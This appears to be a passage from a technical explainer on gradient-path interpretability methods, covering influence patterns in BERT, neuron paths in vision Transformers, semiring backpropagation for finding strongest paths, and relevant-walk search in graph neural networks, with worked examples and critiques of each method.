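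The reduced model scores higher than the original BERT on reflexives and film reviews, which is a reason for caution. The original chose the right pronoun in only 32% of sentences with a male subject and a female noun before the pronoun. To reach 99% overall on gender, the reduced model must have got nearly all of these sentences right, correcting most of the original's mistakes.

This can happen because the search uses the correct answer. It looks for nodes that raise the right word's score relative to the wrong word's, and the test then removes many of the nodes that lower it. A high score on the test shows that the remaining nodes can produce the right answer, but not that they reproduce BERT's own behaviour, including its errors.

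The attention-level patterns did much worse, especially on verbs, where the four scores ranged from 56% to 70%. The embedding-level test keeps all the heads and skip connections between the remaining hidden states, while the attention-level test cuts most of them. For verb agreement, the results therefore give good support for the selected hidden states but only weak support for the heads and skip connections chosen between them.

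### One neuron per layer in vision Transformers

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar layer-by-layer search with a different measure of strength. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and predicts a label for the image. The neurons here are the hidden units of the feed-forward steps. Three of the four models tested have 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so there are about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose one neuron per layer.

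Wang and colleagues began by measuring neurons one at a time, and the results puzzled them. Two of the models have almost the same structure and learned to label the same images, but one of them, MAE-B-16, had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. When Wang and colleagues selected the five most influential neurons for each image, these neurons were distributed across the layers in nearly opposite ways in the two models. They argue that such rankings don't show how information moves through a network, and that every layer should have at least one important neuron to pass it on. But skip connections let information get past a layer without going through any of its feed-forward neurons, so the method's choice of one neuron per layer is an assumption rather than a finding.

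They score a group of neurons by scaling all of them together. The neurons start at zero and rise in step to their actual values w̄₁, …, w̄_N, while the model processes the image. If F is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the joint attribution score is

JAS = (w̄₁ + … + w̄_N) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_N) dα,

where the derivatives are taken with each neuron at α times its actual value. In practice, an average over 20 values of α replaces the integral.

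This resembles integrated gradients, which multiplies each neuron's value by its own average derivative and adds the results to get the change in probability as the neurons go from zero to their actual values. The published formula instead multiplies the total of the values by the total of the derivatives. With values of 2 and 3 and average derivatives of 0.1 and −0.05, integrated gradients gives 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, while the published formula gives 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 1.0086 for their largest model, ViT-L-32, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. So we can't read the score as the amount of probability that the neurons contribute.

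The search starts in the first layer, where it scores every neuron and keeps the one with the highest score. In each later layer, it scores every neuron jointly with those already chosen. For a 12-layer model, this requires 36,864 scores per image. This is greedy search again, and it would miss an early neuron that matters only in combination with a later one.

### A joint score and a product of derivatives

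If any local derivative along a path is zero, the path's weight is zero. The joint score adds up the derivatives of the output with respect to each neuron, whether or not the neurons affect one another. For example, if two neurons in different layers both raise the probability of the correct label but the earlier one has no effect on the later one, their joint score can still be high even though the path through both has weight zero.

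The reverse can also happen. Suppose an early neuron affects the output only through a later one. The path through both may have a large weight. But the joint score sets the value of each chosen neuron directly, so once the later neuron is in the group, changing the earlier one no longer affects the output. Taken as written, the definition gives the earlier neuron a derivative of zero. A "neuron path" is therefore closer to a group of neurons, one from each layer, than to a path in the gradient graph.

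The joint score does have an advantage for neurons that work together. If two neurons can substitute for each other, changing only one may have little effect, and its derivative at the actual input may be near zero. Scaling both down together can show that the output depends on having at least one of them.

### Tests on images

Wang and colleagues compared their method with pattern influence and with choosing the most active neuron in each layer. They set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their values, and measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

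| Change to the neurons | Model | Most active | Pattern influence | Neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| Set to zero | ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| Set to zero | ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| Set to zero | MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |
| Doubled | ViT-B-16 | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| Doubled | ViT-B-32 | −0.45 | +0.83 | +3.06 |
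| Doubled | ViT-L-32 | −0.86 | +1.12 | +5.02 |
| Doubled | MAE-B-16 | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

The neuron paths had the largest effect in every case. For ViT-B-16, zeroing 12 of 36,864 neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, a large drop for so few neurons, though the model evidently still classified most images correctly. The much larger drop for MAE-B-16 shows that joint scores can't be compared between models. MAE-B-16's mean score was 0.0095, less than a hundredth of the score for ViT-L-32, whose accuracy fell by only 5.28 points.

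The gains from doubling have the same explanation as the reduced BERT's high scores. The search uses the correct label to select neurons that make that label more probable, so strengthening them corrects some errors. Doubling therefore can't be used to improve a classifier on new images unless their correct labels are already known.

The comparison with pattern influence is also not entirely fair. Guided pattern refinement measures influence all the way to the output, and at each step it favours nodes with more influence on the quantity of interest. Wang and colleagues' version multiplies derivatives from the input up to the last selected neuron, with no final factor for the label, so it finds neurons that respond strongly to the image, whether or not they affect the classification. The neuron-path method directly optimises its effect on the correct label, and this difference probably accounts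 for some of its lead.

Paths for images of the same class tended to share neurons. In most layers of ViT-B-16, a few neurons appeared in the paths much more often than the rest, and classes with similar meanings used similar neurons. To test how well these neurons could support the model alone, Wang and colleagues used 40 images from each class to find the most frequently selected neurons, removed other feed-forward neurons, and tested the model on the 10 remaining images of that class.

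Keeping only five feed-forward neurons in each of the 12 layers gave an accuracy of 54.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of these neurons are redundant. But the attention heads and skip connections remained, and the choice of neurons for each test image depended on its correct class. Keeping the five most active neurons per layer instead gave 53.2%, so in this test choosing neurons by the joint score improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over the simplest alternative.

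## How can one backward pass find the strongest path exactly?

An exact search requires the weight of the strongest path from each node to the output. Du and colleagues compute this weight for every node in one modified backward pass. In the earlier example, greedy search compared the totals for nodes A and B and wrongly picked A. The modified backward pass instead compares the weights of their strongest paths, 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B, and picks B.

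### From adding paths to comparing them

Suppose influence passes through three stages in a row, with two routes through each. The local derivatives are 5 and 4 in the first stage, 3 and 1 in the second, and 2 and 1 in the third. The eight paths have weights 30, 24, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5 and 4. They add up to 108, which is also the product of the sums for each stage, (5 + 4) × (3 + 1) × (2 + 1).

This is the distributive law again, a × b + a × c = a × (b + c). The left side takes three operations and the right side takes two. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Vieira, 2023) describes the law as a way to factor out the shared parts of a calculation. The law also lets backpropagation add up all the paths while using each arrow only once.

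The same law holds for the maximum if a isn't negative: max(a × b, a × c) = a × max(b, c). We can therefore find the largest of the eight weights by multiplying together the larger number from each stage, which gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30.

Addition and the maximum both work because the shortcut needs only a few properties, and any set of values with these properties is a semiring. It has an "addition" ⊕ and a "multiplication" ⊗ that meet four conditions:

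- The order and grouping of the terms make no difference to ⊕, and adding a special zero element changes nothing.
- The grouping of the factors makes no difference to ⊗, and multiplying by a special one element changes nothing.
- Multiplication distributes over addition.
- Multiplying anything by the zero element gives the zero element.

A semiring doesn't need subtraction or division. This matters because we can't undo a maximum. If max(b, c) and b are both 3, c could be any number up to 3.

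Du and colleagues replace the sum and product in Bauer's formula with ⊕ and ⊗, and make the same replacement in backpropagation. The general algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the network forwards on the chosen input and calculate the local derivative on every arrow.
2. Store the one element at the output and the zero element at every other node.
3. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the inputs. At each node v, take every node u that feeds it. Multiply (⊗) the local derivative on the arrow u → v by the value stored at v, and add (⊕) the result to the value stored at u.

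The sweep visits all the nodes that a node feeds into before it reaches the node itself, so the node's stored value is final by then. The sweep uses each arrow once, as ordinary backpropagation does.

Changing the operations or the arrow labels changes what the sweep calculates. The table shows the results for the input y in f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y at x = 5 and y = 1, where the two paths from y have weights 4 and −1.

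| ⊕ | ⊗ | Label on each arrow | What the sweep calculates | Result for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| or | and | true | whether any path leads to the output | true |
| + | × | 1 | the number of paths | 2 |
| + | × | local derivative | the gradient | 3 |
| max | × | absolute value of the local derivative | the largest absolute path weight | 4 |

Du and colleagues also use a semiring of number pairs to measure how evenly the gradient spreads over the paths.

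### Recovering the path

The maximum gives the weight of the strongest path but not its route. To recover the route, the algorithm also stores a back-pointer at each node, recording which arrow produced that node's maximum. Following the back-pointers from the source to the output traces the strongest path.

In the example, the sweep starts with 1 at f. The arrows a → f and c → f both have local derivative 1, so a and c each get 1 and a pointer to f. The arrow b → c also has local derivative 1, so b gets 1 and a pointer to c. The arrow from y to c gives 4 × 1 = 4 and the arrow from y to b gives −1 × 1 = −1, so y gets 4 and a pointer to c. Following the pointers from y gives the direct route, y → c → f. The same sweep finds that the strongest path from x goes through the exponential and has weight 148.4, while the path through the subtraction has weight 1.

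If two arrows tie for the maximum, the pointer could go to either. Vieira notes that tie-breaking can be built into the semiring by storing further entries with each weight and using them to choose between equal weights.

A word enters a language model as a vector, and each number in that vector is a source node. Du and colleagues study a BERT model with 512 of these nodes per word. They combine the values stored at the nodes with ⊕, which for the strongest path means taking the maximum, so the path starts at just one of the 512 numbers.

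The search also finds the strongest path for a single input. It can't find the path with the largest average weight over a range of inputs, as Lu and colleagues pointed out about dynamic programming.

### Negative derivatives

Multiplication doesn't distribute over the maximum when the multiplier is negative. For example, −1 × max(2, 3) = −3, but max(−1 × 2, −1 × 3) = −2. Signed numbers with the maximum and ordinary multiplication therefore don't form a semiring.

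In a network, the failure can hide the strongest path. Suppose two routes lead from node u to the output, with weights 1 and −10, and the arrow from v to u has local derivative −1. The complete paths from v then have weights −1 and 10. A sweep that keeps only the maximum stores 1 at u and discards the −10 route that the best path from v uses, so it reports −1 for v instead of 10.

Du and colleagues overlook this in the main text, where they define the max-product semiring over all the real numbers and plus and minus infinity. Its zero element, minus infinity, doesn't work either, because multiplying it by −1 gives plus infinity. Their implementation in the appendix avoids the problem by storing the most positive and the most negative path weight at each node, with a back-pointer for each.

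Suppose the arrow from v to u has local derivative w, and the largest and smallest path weights from u are H and L. If w is zero or positive, the largest path weight from v through this arrow is w × H and the smallest is w × L. If w is negative, the largest is w × L and the smallest is w × H. Node v stores the largest and smallest values across all its outgoing arrows. In the last example, u stores 1 and −10, so v correctly gets 10 and −1.

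Each node only needs to store two values, the maximum and minimum over its paths, however many paths there are. This is enough because multiplying a list of numbers by w either keeps their order or reverses it, so the extremes of the new list come from the extremes of the old one. These pairs form a semiring. Adding two pairs means taking the larger maximum and the smaller minimum, and multiplying them means taking the largest and smallest of the four products of their entries. The zero element is an empty pair.

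To trace the most positive path, we start with the pointer for the maximum and switch between the maximum and minimum pointers each time the path crosses an arrow with a negative derivative. For example, the path of weight 10 starts at v's maximum and continues from u's minimum.

### Absolute values and longest paths

Taking the absolute value of every local derivative is simpler. The numbers are then never negative, so the distributive law holds and one value per node is enough. The sweep finds the path with the most influence in either direction, and we can multiply the original derivatives along it to see whether it raises or lowers the output.

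Storing both extremes also finds the path with the largest absolute weight, because that path must be either the most positive or the most negative one. For f at x = 0.5 and y = 1, where the two definitions pick different paths, y stores both weights, −0.5 and −1. Storing both takes about twice as much computation and memory, but the researcher doesn't have to choose between the two definitions in advance.

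With absolute values, the task becomes the familiar computer science problem of finding the longest path through a graph. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the path with the largest product of |w| also has the largest sum of log |w|. This makes it the longest path if we treat log |w| as the length of an arrow. Finding a longest path is very hard in graphs with loops, but a computation graph has none, so a single sweep is enough. Andrew Viterbi published the best-known algorithm of this kind in 1967, for decoding messages sent over noisy channels, and the semiring of the maximum and multiplication is named after him. Logarithms also keep products of many small derivatives from becoming too small for the computer to represent.

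### Why the arrows must carry single numbers

In Lu and colleagues' coarse graphs, each node is a whole vector, such as a hidden state. The local derivative between two vectors is a Jacobian matrix, a table of how much each number in one vector changes with each number in the other. Matrix multiplication distributes over matrix addition, so ordinary backpropagation still works on these graphs, but the search for the strongest path does not.

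The search can discard the weaker of two partial paths because multiplying both by the same non-negative number never reverses their order. Multiplying by a matrix can. Suppose two partial paths from the same node have derivatives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we rank (1, 0) higher. If the next arrow's matrix swaps the two entries, the higher-ranked path then has derivative (0, 1) and the lower-ranked one has (1, 0), so the same rule reverses their ranking. Ranking the two equally doesn't help, because another matrix could keep the first entry and set the second to zero, which would leave one path's derivative unchanged and make the other's zero.

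One way around this is to replace each matrix with its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Norms are non-negative numbers, so the sweep can find the path with the largest product of norms. But this product is only an upper bound on the path's strength. For example, suppose one matrix on a path keeps only the first entry of a two-entry vector and the next keeps only the second. Both have norm 1, so their norms multiply to 1, but the path carries no influence because the product of the matrices is zero.

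The bound can still rule paths out. If the matrices along one path multiply to a result with norm 2, every path whose product of norms is below 2 must be weaker. A researcher could list paths from the highest bound to the lowest, calculate the true strength of each, and stop when the next bound falls below the best true strength so far. This would be certain to find the strongest path, but loose bounds could mean checking an enormous number of paths.

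Du and colleagues avoid the difficulty by making each individual number a node. Their search is exact on that graph, but it can't identify which component carries the most influence. Suppose one attention head has a single path of weight 1, while another has 500 paths of weight 0.01 each. The strongest path goes through the first head, even though the second carries five times as much influence in total.

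### The strongest k paths

The strongest path may be only slightly stronger than the next one, so it helps to find the top few. Vieira describes a semiring for this whose values are sorted lists of up to k numbers. "Adding" two lists means merging them and keeping the best k entries. "Multiplying" them means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other and keeping the best k products.

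In the three-stage example with k = 2, the backward pass starts at the third stage, which gives the list [2, 1]. In the second stage, the route with derivative 3 turns this into [6, 3] and the route with derivative 1 leaves it at [2, 1], so the merged list is [6, 3]. In the first stage, the two routes give [30, 15] and [24, 12], so the merged list is [30, 24]. These are the two largest of the eight path weights.

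Keeping only k entries never loses a path that belongs in the final list. If the rest of a path isn't among the best k from the next node, then at least k other continuations from that node are at least as strong, and each makes a complete path at least as strong. This holds for non-negative numbers because multiplying by them preserves order. With signed numbers, each node would have to keep its k most positive and its k most negative paths. Du and colleagues mention the top-k semiring, which goes back to work by Joshua Goodman in the late 1990s, but leave it for future research.

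### Walks through graph neural networks

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to graph neural networks and did find the top k paths. A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule whose vertices are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. It keeps a vector for each vertex, and each layer updates that vector using the neighbours' vectors.

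A vertex-level walk specifies one vertex in each layer, such as three atoms that pass information along in turn. A neuron-level walk also specifies one number in the vector at each vertex, so it is a single path through the computation graph. A vertex-level walk represents all the neuron-level walks that visit its vertices in order, much like an influence pattern that specifies a vector in every layer.

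#### Relevance in place of derivatives

Xiong and colleagues measure the strength of a walk by its relevance. They start with the network's output score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit passes its score to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its total. If unit i has value h_i and a learned weight w_ij to unit j, its share of j's score is

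h_i·w_ij / Σ_k h_k·w_kj.

The relevance of a neuron-level walk is the output score multiplied by all the shares along the walk. Since this is a product of single numbers, the same backward sweep can maximise it.

In the basic version of this rule, a walk's relevance equals the input value times the path weight if the network has ReLU units and no fixed offsets. The denominator in each share is the total input to unit j, which equals h_j if the unit is active. Since h_j is also in the numerator of the next share, the two cancel all along the walk, leaving the input value times the learned weights, whose product is the path weight. Xiong and colleagues mostly use a variant that strengthens the positive weights by a factor set by a parameter γ, which makes the cancellation inexact.

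#### Finding the top walks

Shares can be negative, so the sign problem returns. Xiong and colleagues search for walks in decreasing order of absolute relevance until they have found k positive ones. The number of walks they must find depends on the network. On a set of molecules, more than half of the top walks were positive when γ was at least 0.2. In one of their artificial graphs, though, the first 64 walks were all negative and the 65th was positive. Storing both extremes at each node, as Du and colleagues do, would find the most positive walk directly.

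To get the next-best walks, Xiong and colleagues use a procedure that Dennis Nilsson published in 1998. It splits the remaining walks into groups according to where they first depart from the best one, and finds the best walk in each group. In the three-stage example, the best path has weight 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. The other seven paths fall into three groups:

- The paths that differ in the first stage, of which the best has weight 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.
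- The paths that share the first stage and differ in the second, of which the best has weight 5 × 1 × 2 = 10.
- The path that shares the first two stages and differs in the third, with weight 5 × 3 × 1 = 15.

The second-best path therefore has weight 24. Splitting up the rest of its group in the same way gives new candidates of weight 8 and 12. The best remaining candidate has weight 15, so it is the third-best path. The researcher can keep finding paths this way without choosing k in advance.

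Each further walk takes little extra computation because the values and pointers from the first sweep already give the best way to finish a walk from any point. Let L be the number of layers, M the number of vertices and N the largest number of entries in a vertex's vector. The first sweep takes time proportional to L·M²·N², which is roughly the number of arrows. The procedure also needs memory proportional to this number, because it stores the share on every arrow. Collecting K̃ walks adds time proportional to K̃·L²·M·N. Xiong and colleagues prove that, if the top K̃ walks by absolute relevance include k positive ones, this procedure finds the k most positive walks exactly.

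The result was checked on small artificial graphs, in which the network had to recognise which of two shapes was attached to a random graph. For one graph of each type, the 100 walks from the search were in the same order as in a ranking of every possible walk. The search took 3.4 seconds and the full ranking took over three hours.

The lists also show that the strongest path can be only marginally stronger than many others. In one graph, the relevance of the top 54 walks ranged only from 0.12953489 to 0.12953492. They all went through the same sequence of neurons and differed only in which of five vertices they visited. Reporting only the top walk would have made its vertices seem more important than these nearly equal scores justify.

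#### Vertex-level walks are approximate

In chemistry explanations, atoms matter more than neurons. But the relevance of a vertex-level walk is a sum over its neuron-level walks, which makes it a product of matrices. The best way to continue from a vertex then depends on how the walk reached it, so the exact method no longer applies.

Xiong and colleagues use an approximation that chooses the next vertex at each backward step by adding up the relevance over all the neurons, as if every neuron mattered equally to the earlier part of the walk. This choice would be exact if the columns within each matrix of shares were identical. On four datasets, the columns were fairly similar to their average, with a mean cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

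In comparisons with an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each dataset, the approximation usually found the right walks when γ was at least 0.2 but did poorly when γ was zero. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, under which relevance reduces to the input times the path weight, so these results give little reason to use the approximation with plain gradients.

The largest test simulated an infection spreading among 1,000 people over four time steps. Xiong and colleagues trained a network to predict who would be infected, then used the top walks for each infected person to guess the chain of people the infection had passed through to reach them. The top five walks included the true chain 94.22% of the time. This shows that the walks the search found were informative, but not whether they were the network's most relevant ones, because an exhaustive search is impossible here.

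| Search | Small graph, about 25 vertices | Infection graph, 1,000 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Top walk | 0.003 seconds | 0.137 seconds |
| Top 25 walks | 0.123 seconds | 1.217 seconds |
| Top 1,000 walks | 2.574 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Every walk | 15.879 seconds | over 10¹¹ seconds (about 3,000 years) |

The vertex-level search also needs much less memory, because it can work from the vertex vectors and learned weights without storing a share for every arrow. For one layer of the network in the infection test, this reduces the storage from about a billion numbers to about a million. Xiong and colleagues point out that both searches would work on any feed-forward network that has a suitable relevance rule, with groups of neurons taking the place of vertices.

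### The cost in practice

The experiments by Du and colleagues were slow, even though the method's running time is proportional to the number of arrows, as in ordinary backpropagation. Running their three semirings together took up to several minutes per sentence on a BERT model with only six layers. All their experiments took about 10 hours of processor time.

The software is part of the reason. The method needs access to every step of the backward pass, which standard tools don't readily allow, so Du and colleagues built their own library. They based it on Brunoflow, a small teaching library, and wrote the code to be readable rather than fast.

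The graph's size is a more basic obstacle. When BERT multiplies a vector of 512 numbers by a 512 × 512 matrix, the graph gains about 262,000 arrows for each token. Ordinary backpropagation handles them all in one highly optimised matrix multiplication. The search for the strongest path needs a version of this multiplication that takes the maximum instead of adding and records which entry was largest.

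In 2024, a student at ETH Zürich, where Du works, proposed adding the method to PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The proposal, *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, appeared on PyTorch's developer forum and mentioned plans to apply the method to language models such as Llama 2. A PyTorch developer replied that the library's formulas for the backward pass have multiplication built in, so rewriting them for other semirings would take a lot of work. He suggested instead defining an array type whose "add" operation takes the maximum, and using it with the existing backward pass.

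His short demonstration used the function x² + x, which has two paths from x, with weights 2x and 1. At x = 1 the ordinary gradient is 3 and the modified pass correctly returned 2. At x = 0.1 the gradient is 1.2 and the modified pass returned 1. The demonstration supports only a few basic operations, though. It doesn't keep the most negative weight, so it would make the sign error described above on a real network, and it doesn't keep back-pointers, so it couldn't recover a path.

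Many of the additions in a backward pass happen inside larger operations. A matrix multiplication adds up many products, and the backward step for an operation that reuses one number across a whole array adds up the gradients from every use. Replacing only the additions that appear as separate operations would leave these sums in place, and the result would be neither a gradient nor the weight of a path.

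The exchange also gave a simple example in which the way a function is written changes its largest path weight. The expressions y = 2x and y = x + x define the same function, with gradient 2, but the first has one path of weight 2 and the second has two paths of weight 1. Anyone implementing the method therefore has to decide which internal sums count as separate paths, and two libraries that decide differently could report different strongest paths for the same network.

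*The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (Maene and De Raedt, 2025) cites Du and colleagues' semiring algorithm and develops a more efficient version for logic circuits, which represent logical formulas as graphs of "and" and "or" operations. At a node that multiplies many values, the derivative for each value is the product of all the others. Calculating each of these products separately repeats a lot of work, so the paper's program, Kompyle, builds running products from both ends of the list and combines them. Kompyle also needs memory proportional only to the number of nodes, while the simple version needs memory proportional to the number of arrows.

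On 100 formulas from a 2021 competition, Kompyle took an average of 7.8 milliseconds to calculate an ordinary gradient. The simple version, which Maene and De Raedt attribute to Du and colleagues, took 289 milliseconds in the same program, and PyTorch took 7,662. PyTorch was slow because its design doesn't suit very large graphs of tiny operations. A neural network split into single numbers is also such a graph, so specialised software might speed up the search for strongest paths considerably. But Kompyle's handling of long products may not help, because most arrows in a neural network come from matrix multiplications, whose individual products have only two factors.

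## Which branch of a Transformer layer does the strongest path take?

The strongest path through BERT passes through many individual numbers, few of which are meaningful on their own. Du and colleagues therefore examine the path only at each layer's main branching point, where a token's hidden state enters the attention step. There, the path can follow the skip connection or go through the token's query, key or value.

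The backward pass computes the weight of the strongest path to the output through each branch, so comparing these four weights shows which branch the top gradient path takes for any token in any layer. If the weights are 0.9 for the skip connection, 0.2 for the key, 0.1 for the value and 0.05 for the query, the path takes the skip connection.

Du and colleagues interpret a high weight as a sign that the branch is critical to the prediction. To judge this interpretation, we need to know what makes a branch's weight high or low.

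### Derivatives through the value, key and query

Take one attention head, and let i be the token that receives information, such as the blank. If q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, the head calculates its scores s, attention weights a and output o as follows:

s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij·v_j

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Let g be the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to the head's output o_i. *FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a fast way to run attention on graphics cards, derives the rest step by step:

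1. **Value.** The output contains v_j multiplied by a_ij, so the derivative with respect to v_j is a_ij·g.
2. **Attention weight.** Raising a_ij alone adds more of v_j to the output, so the derivative with respect to a_ij is g·v_j.
3. **Score.** The attention weights must add up to 1, so a higher score for token j raises a_ij and lowers all the others. The derivative of a_ij with respect to s_ij is a_ij·(1 − a_ij), and that of any other weight a_im is −a_im·a_ij. Multiplying each of these by g·v for the token concerned and adding them up gives a_ij·[g·(v_j − o_i)].
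4. **Key.** The score changes with k_j at the rate q_i/√d, so the derivative with respect to k_j is a_ij·[g·(v_j − o_i)]·q_i/√d.
5. **Query.** The query affects every score at once, and s_ij changes with q_i at the rate k_j/√d. The derivative with respect to q_i is therefore Σ_j a_ij·[g·(v_j − o_i)]·k_j/√d.

If several tokens attend to token j, its key and value each receive the sum of these terms over those tokens. Software for current hardware still uses the same formulas. For example, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts them to low-precision arithmetic.

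The derivative through the value depends only on the attention weight and g. The derivative through the key also depends on v_j − o_i, the difference between token j's value and the average value the head already returns. If all the values are the same, moving attention from one token to another changes nothing, so the derivative through every key is zero. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, call this difference an advantage, signed so that a positive advantage means more attention would help. During training, attention shifts towards tokens with better values than the current average and away from those with worse values.

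A two-token example with single numbers instead of vectors shows how the branches compare. Both attention weights are 0.5, the values are 1 and 0, the query is 2, and g and d are both 1. The output is then 0.5.

| Branch | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First token's value | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| First token's key | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 | 0.5 |
| Second token's value | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Second token's key | 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × 2 | −0.5 |

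Raising the first token's value by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the output. Raising its key by 0.1 increases its attention weight from 0.5 to about 0.55, which also adds about 0.05. Raising the second token's key has the opposite effect, because it moves attention to a token whose value is below average.

The query has a derivative of zero in this example. The attention weights can only be equal if the two keys are equal, and changing the query then changes both scores by the same amount. A query can matter only if the tokens with useful values have different keys from the rest.

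With a query of 2, the derivatives through the first token's key and value are both 0.5. Raising the query to 4 doubles the key's derivative to 1 and leaves the value's unchanged. Larger differences between the values also increase the key's derivative without affecting the value's. If nearly all the attention goes to one token, though, the derivatives through the keys and the query shrink towards zero. *Echo* (2026) proves this for the query.

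Keys don't seem to have the advantage by default. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) cites a 2020 observation by Liu and colleagues that gradients are usually smaller for the learned matrices that produce queries and keys than for the one that produces values. This evidence is only indirect, because those gradients are with respect to the learned weights, not the hidden states.

### A single path through a key

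The formulas above give the total derivative through each branch, but the top gradient path uses only the strongest single path. For keys, the two can differ even in the two-token example.

Suppose the graph splits the softmax into exponentiating each score, summing the exponentials, and dividing each exponential by the sum. Increasing the first key increases the first exponential, which directly increases the first attention weight. This path has weight 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. The larger exponential also increases the sum, which reduces both attention weights. The path through the sum and the first attention weight has weight −0.5, and the path through the sum and the second attention weight has weight 0 because the second token's value is 0. The paths through the key still total 0.5, but the strongest of them now has twice the weight of the path through the value.

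If the graph instead treats the softmax as one operation, with an arrow from each score to each attention weight, the strongest path through the first key has weight 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, and the paths tie again. So whether the top gradient path goes through a key or a value can depend on how the software splits the softmax into operations.

Adding the same amount to both values has a similar effect. With values of 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 0, the derivative through the first key is still 0.5, because it depends only on the difference between the values. But if the softmax counts as one operation, the two paths through that key now have weights 1.5 and −1, so the stronger path's weight is three times the total derivative.

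### A task with a predictable answer

Du and colleagues first tried the method on a task for which they could predict the important branches. A small Transformer had to decide whether the first number in a sequence appears again later. For example, the answer is true for 1, 4, 6, 1 and false for 3, 4, 6, 2. They generated 10,000 sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, in which the first number could recur at most once. The Transformer had one layer with two attention heads and hidden states of 16 numbers each. They trained it until it classified every validation sequence correctly.

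The natural way to solve the task is to compare the first number with all the others, and attention compares a query with a set of keys. Du and colleagues so predicted that the strongest path would go through the query for the first token and the keys for the other tokens. They expected the key of the repeated token, if there was one, to have an especially high weight.

The results matched all of these predictions, and the highest weight for any token was through the repeated token's key. We would also expect this from the formula for keys if the first token attends strongly to the repeated one and the repeated token's value differs from the others.

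The experiment jointly tests the assumptions that the network compares the numbers in the predicted way and that the top gradient path reveals this. Attention could also make the comparison in reverse, by matching each later token's query against the first token's key. If the strongest paths had gone that way, the prediction would have failed even if the method worked perfectly. The prediction succeeded, which supports both assumptions, but Du and colleagues didn't disable the query or the keys to confirm that the network relied on them. The network also had only one layer, so the test couldn't show what happens when a path can follow several skip connections in a row.

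### Subjects and attractors in BERT

Du and colleagues' second experiment used subject-verb agreement and a BERT model with six layers and eight attention heads per layer. They took 1,000 sentences from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's collection and used a language-processing program to find the subject and the attractors in each. They then removed the sentences in which BERT split the subject or an attractor into several tokens. That left 670 sentences, each with at least one attractor and a blank in place of a present-tense verb.

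For each layer, they compared the strongest paths through the four branches for the subject, for the attractors, and for all the tokens on average:

- **Subjects:** in the layers before the last, the top gradient path mostly took the skip connection. In the last layer it always went through attention, with 76% of the path weight going through the keys.
- **Attractors:** in the last layer the path again went entirely through attention and mainly through the keys. The path weights were smaller than for subjects, especially in the keys.
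- **All tokens:** the path mostly took the skip connection in every layer, including the last. The rest was more evenly divided between keys and values.

Du and colleagues call the 76% a share of the gradient, but they mean the weight of the strongest paths. The ordinary gradient could be divided differently between the branches.

### What the last layer forces

BERT makes its prediction from the blank's final hidden state. In the last layer, the subject's skip connection and query lead only to the subject's own final hidden state, so any path from the subject to the prediction must go through the subject's key or value in that layer.

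The switch to attention in the last layer would happen for every word except the blank, even in a network with random weights, so it doesn't reveal how BERT handles agreement. The measurement adds the split between the two remaining branches, 76% for the keys and 24% for the values.

The earlier layers are more informative about the route. The strongest path usually stays at the subject until the last layer, although a path could also move to the blank in the second layer and follow the blank's skip connections to the end. Lu and colleagues found the same route in an example from their study of BERT, where the influence of the word "farmers" stayed at its position until it entered an attention head in the last layer. They used a different search and a different measure of influence, so this route is less likely to be a peculiarity of one method.

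### The skip connection's advantage

A skip connection has a derivative of 1 whatever the network has learned, while the derivative along a path through attention is a product of several numbers that are often much smaller. The strongest path may therefore tend to take skip connections for reasons that have little to do with their importance.

For a token that attends to itself, we can compare the skip connection, which has weight 1, with a path through the token's value. This path goes from one number in the hidden state, through one of the 512 numbers in the heads' value vectors, to a number in the attention step's output. Its weight is the attention weight times two learned weights, one from the matrix that computes the values and one from the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. If the attention weight is 0.5 and both learned weights are 0.1, the path has weight 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 =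 0.005, which is 1/200 of the skip connection's weight. There are 512 such paths between the same two numbers, and if they all had this weight, they would add up to 2.56. The top gradient path would still take the skip connection, because each of the 512 paths is weaker on its own.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured a related effect in image classifiers. One of their networks had 54 modules, each with a skip connection around it. To measure paths of a given length, they chose that many modules at random, sent the gradient back through those modules and around all the others, and recorded its size at the input. They did this 1,000 times for each length. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path.

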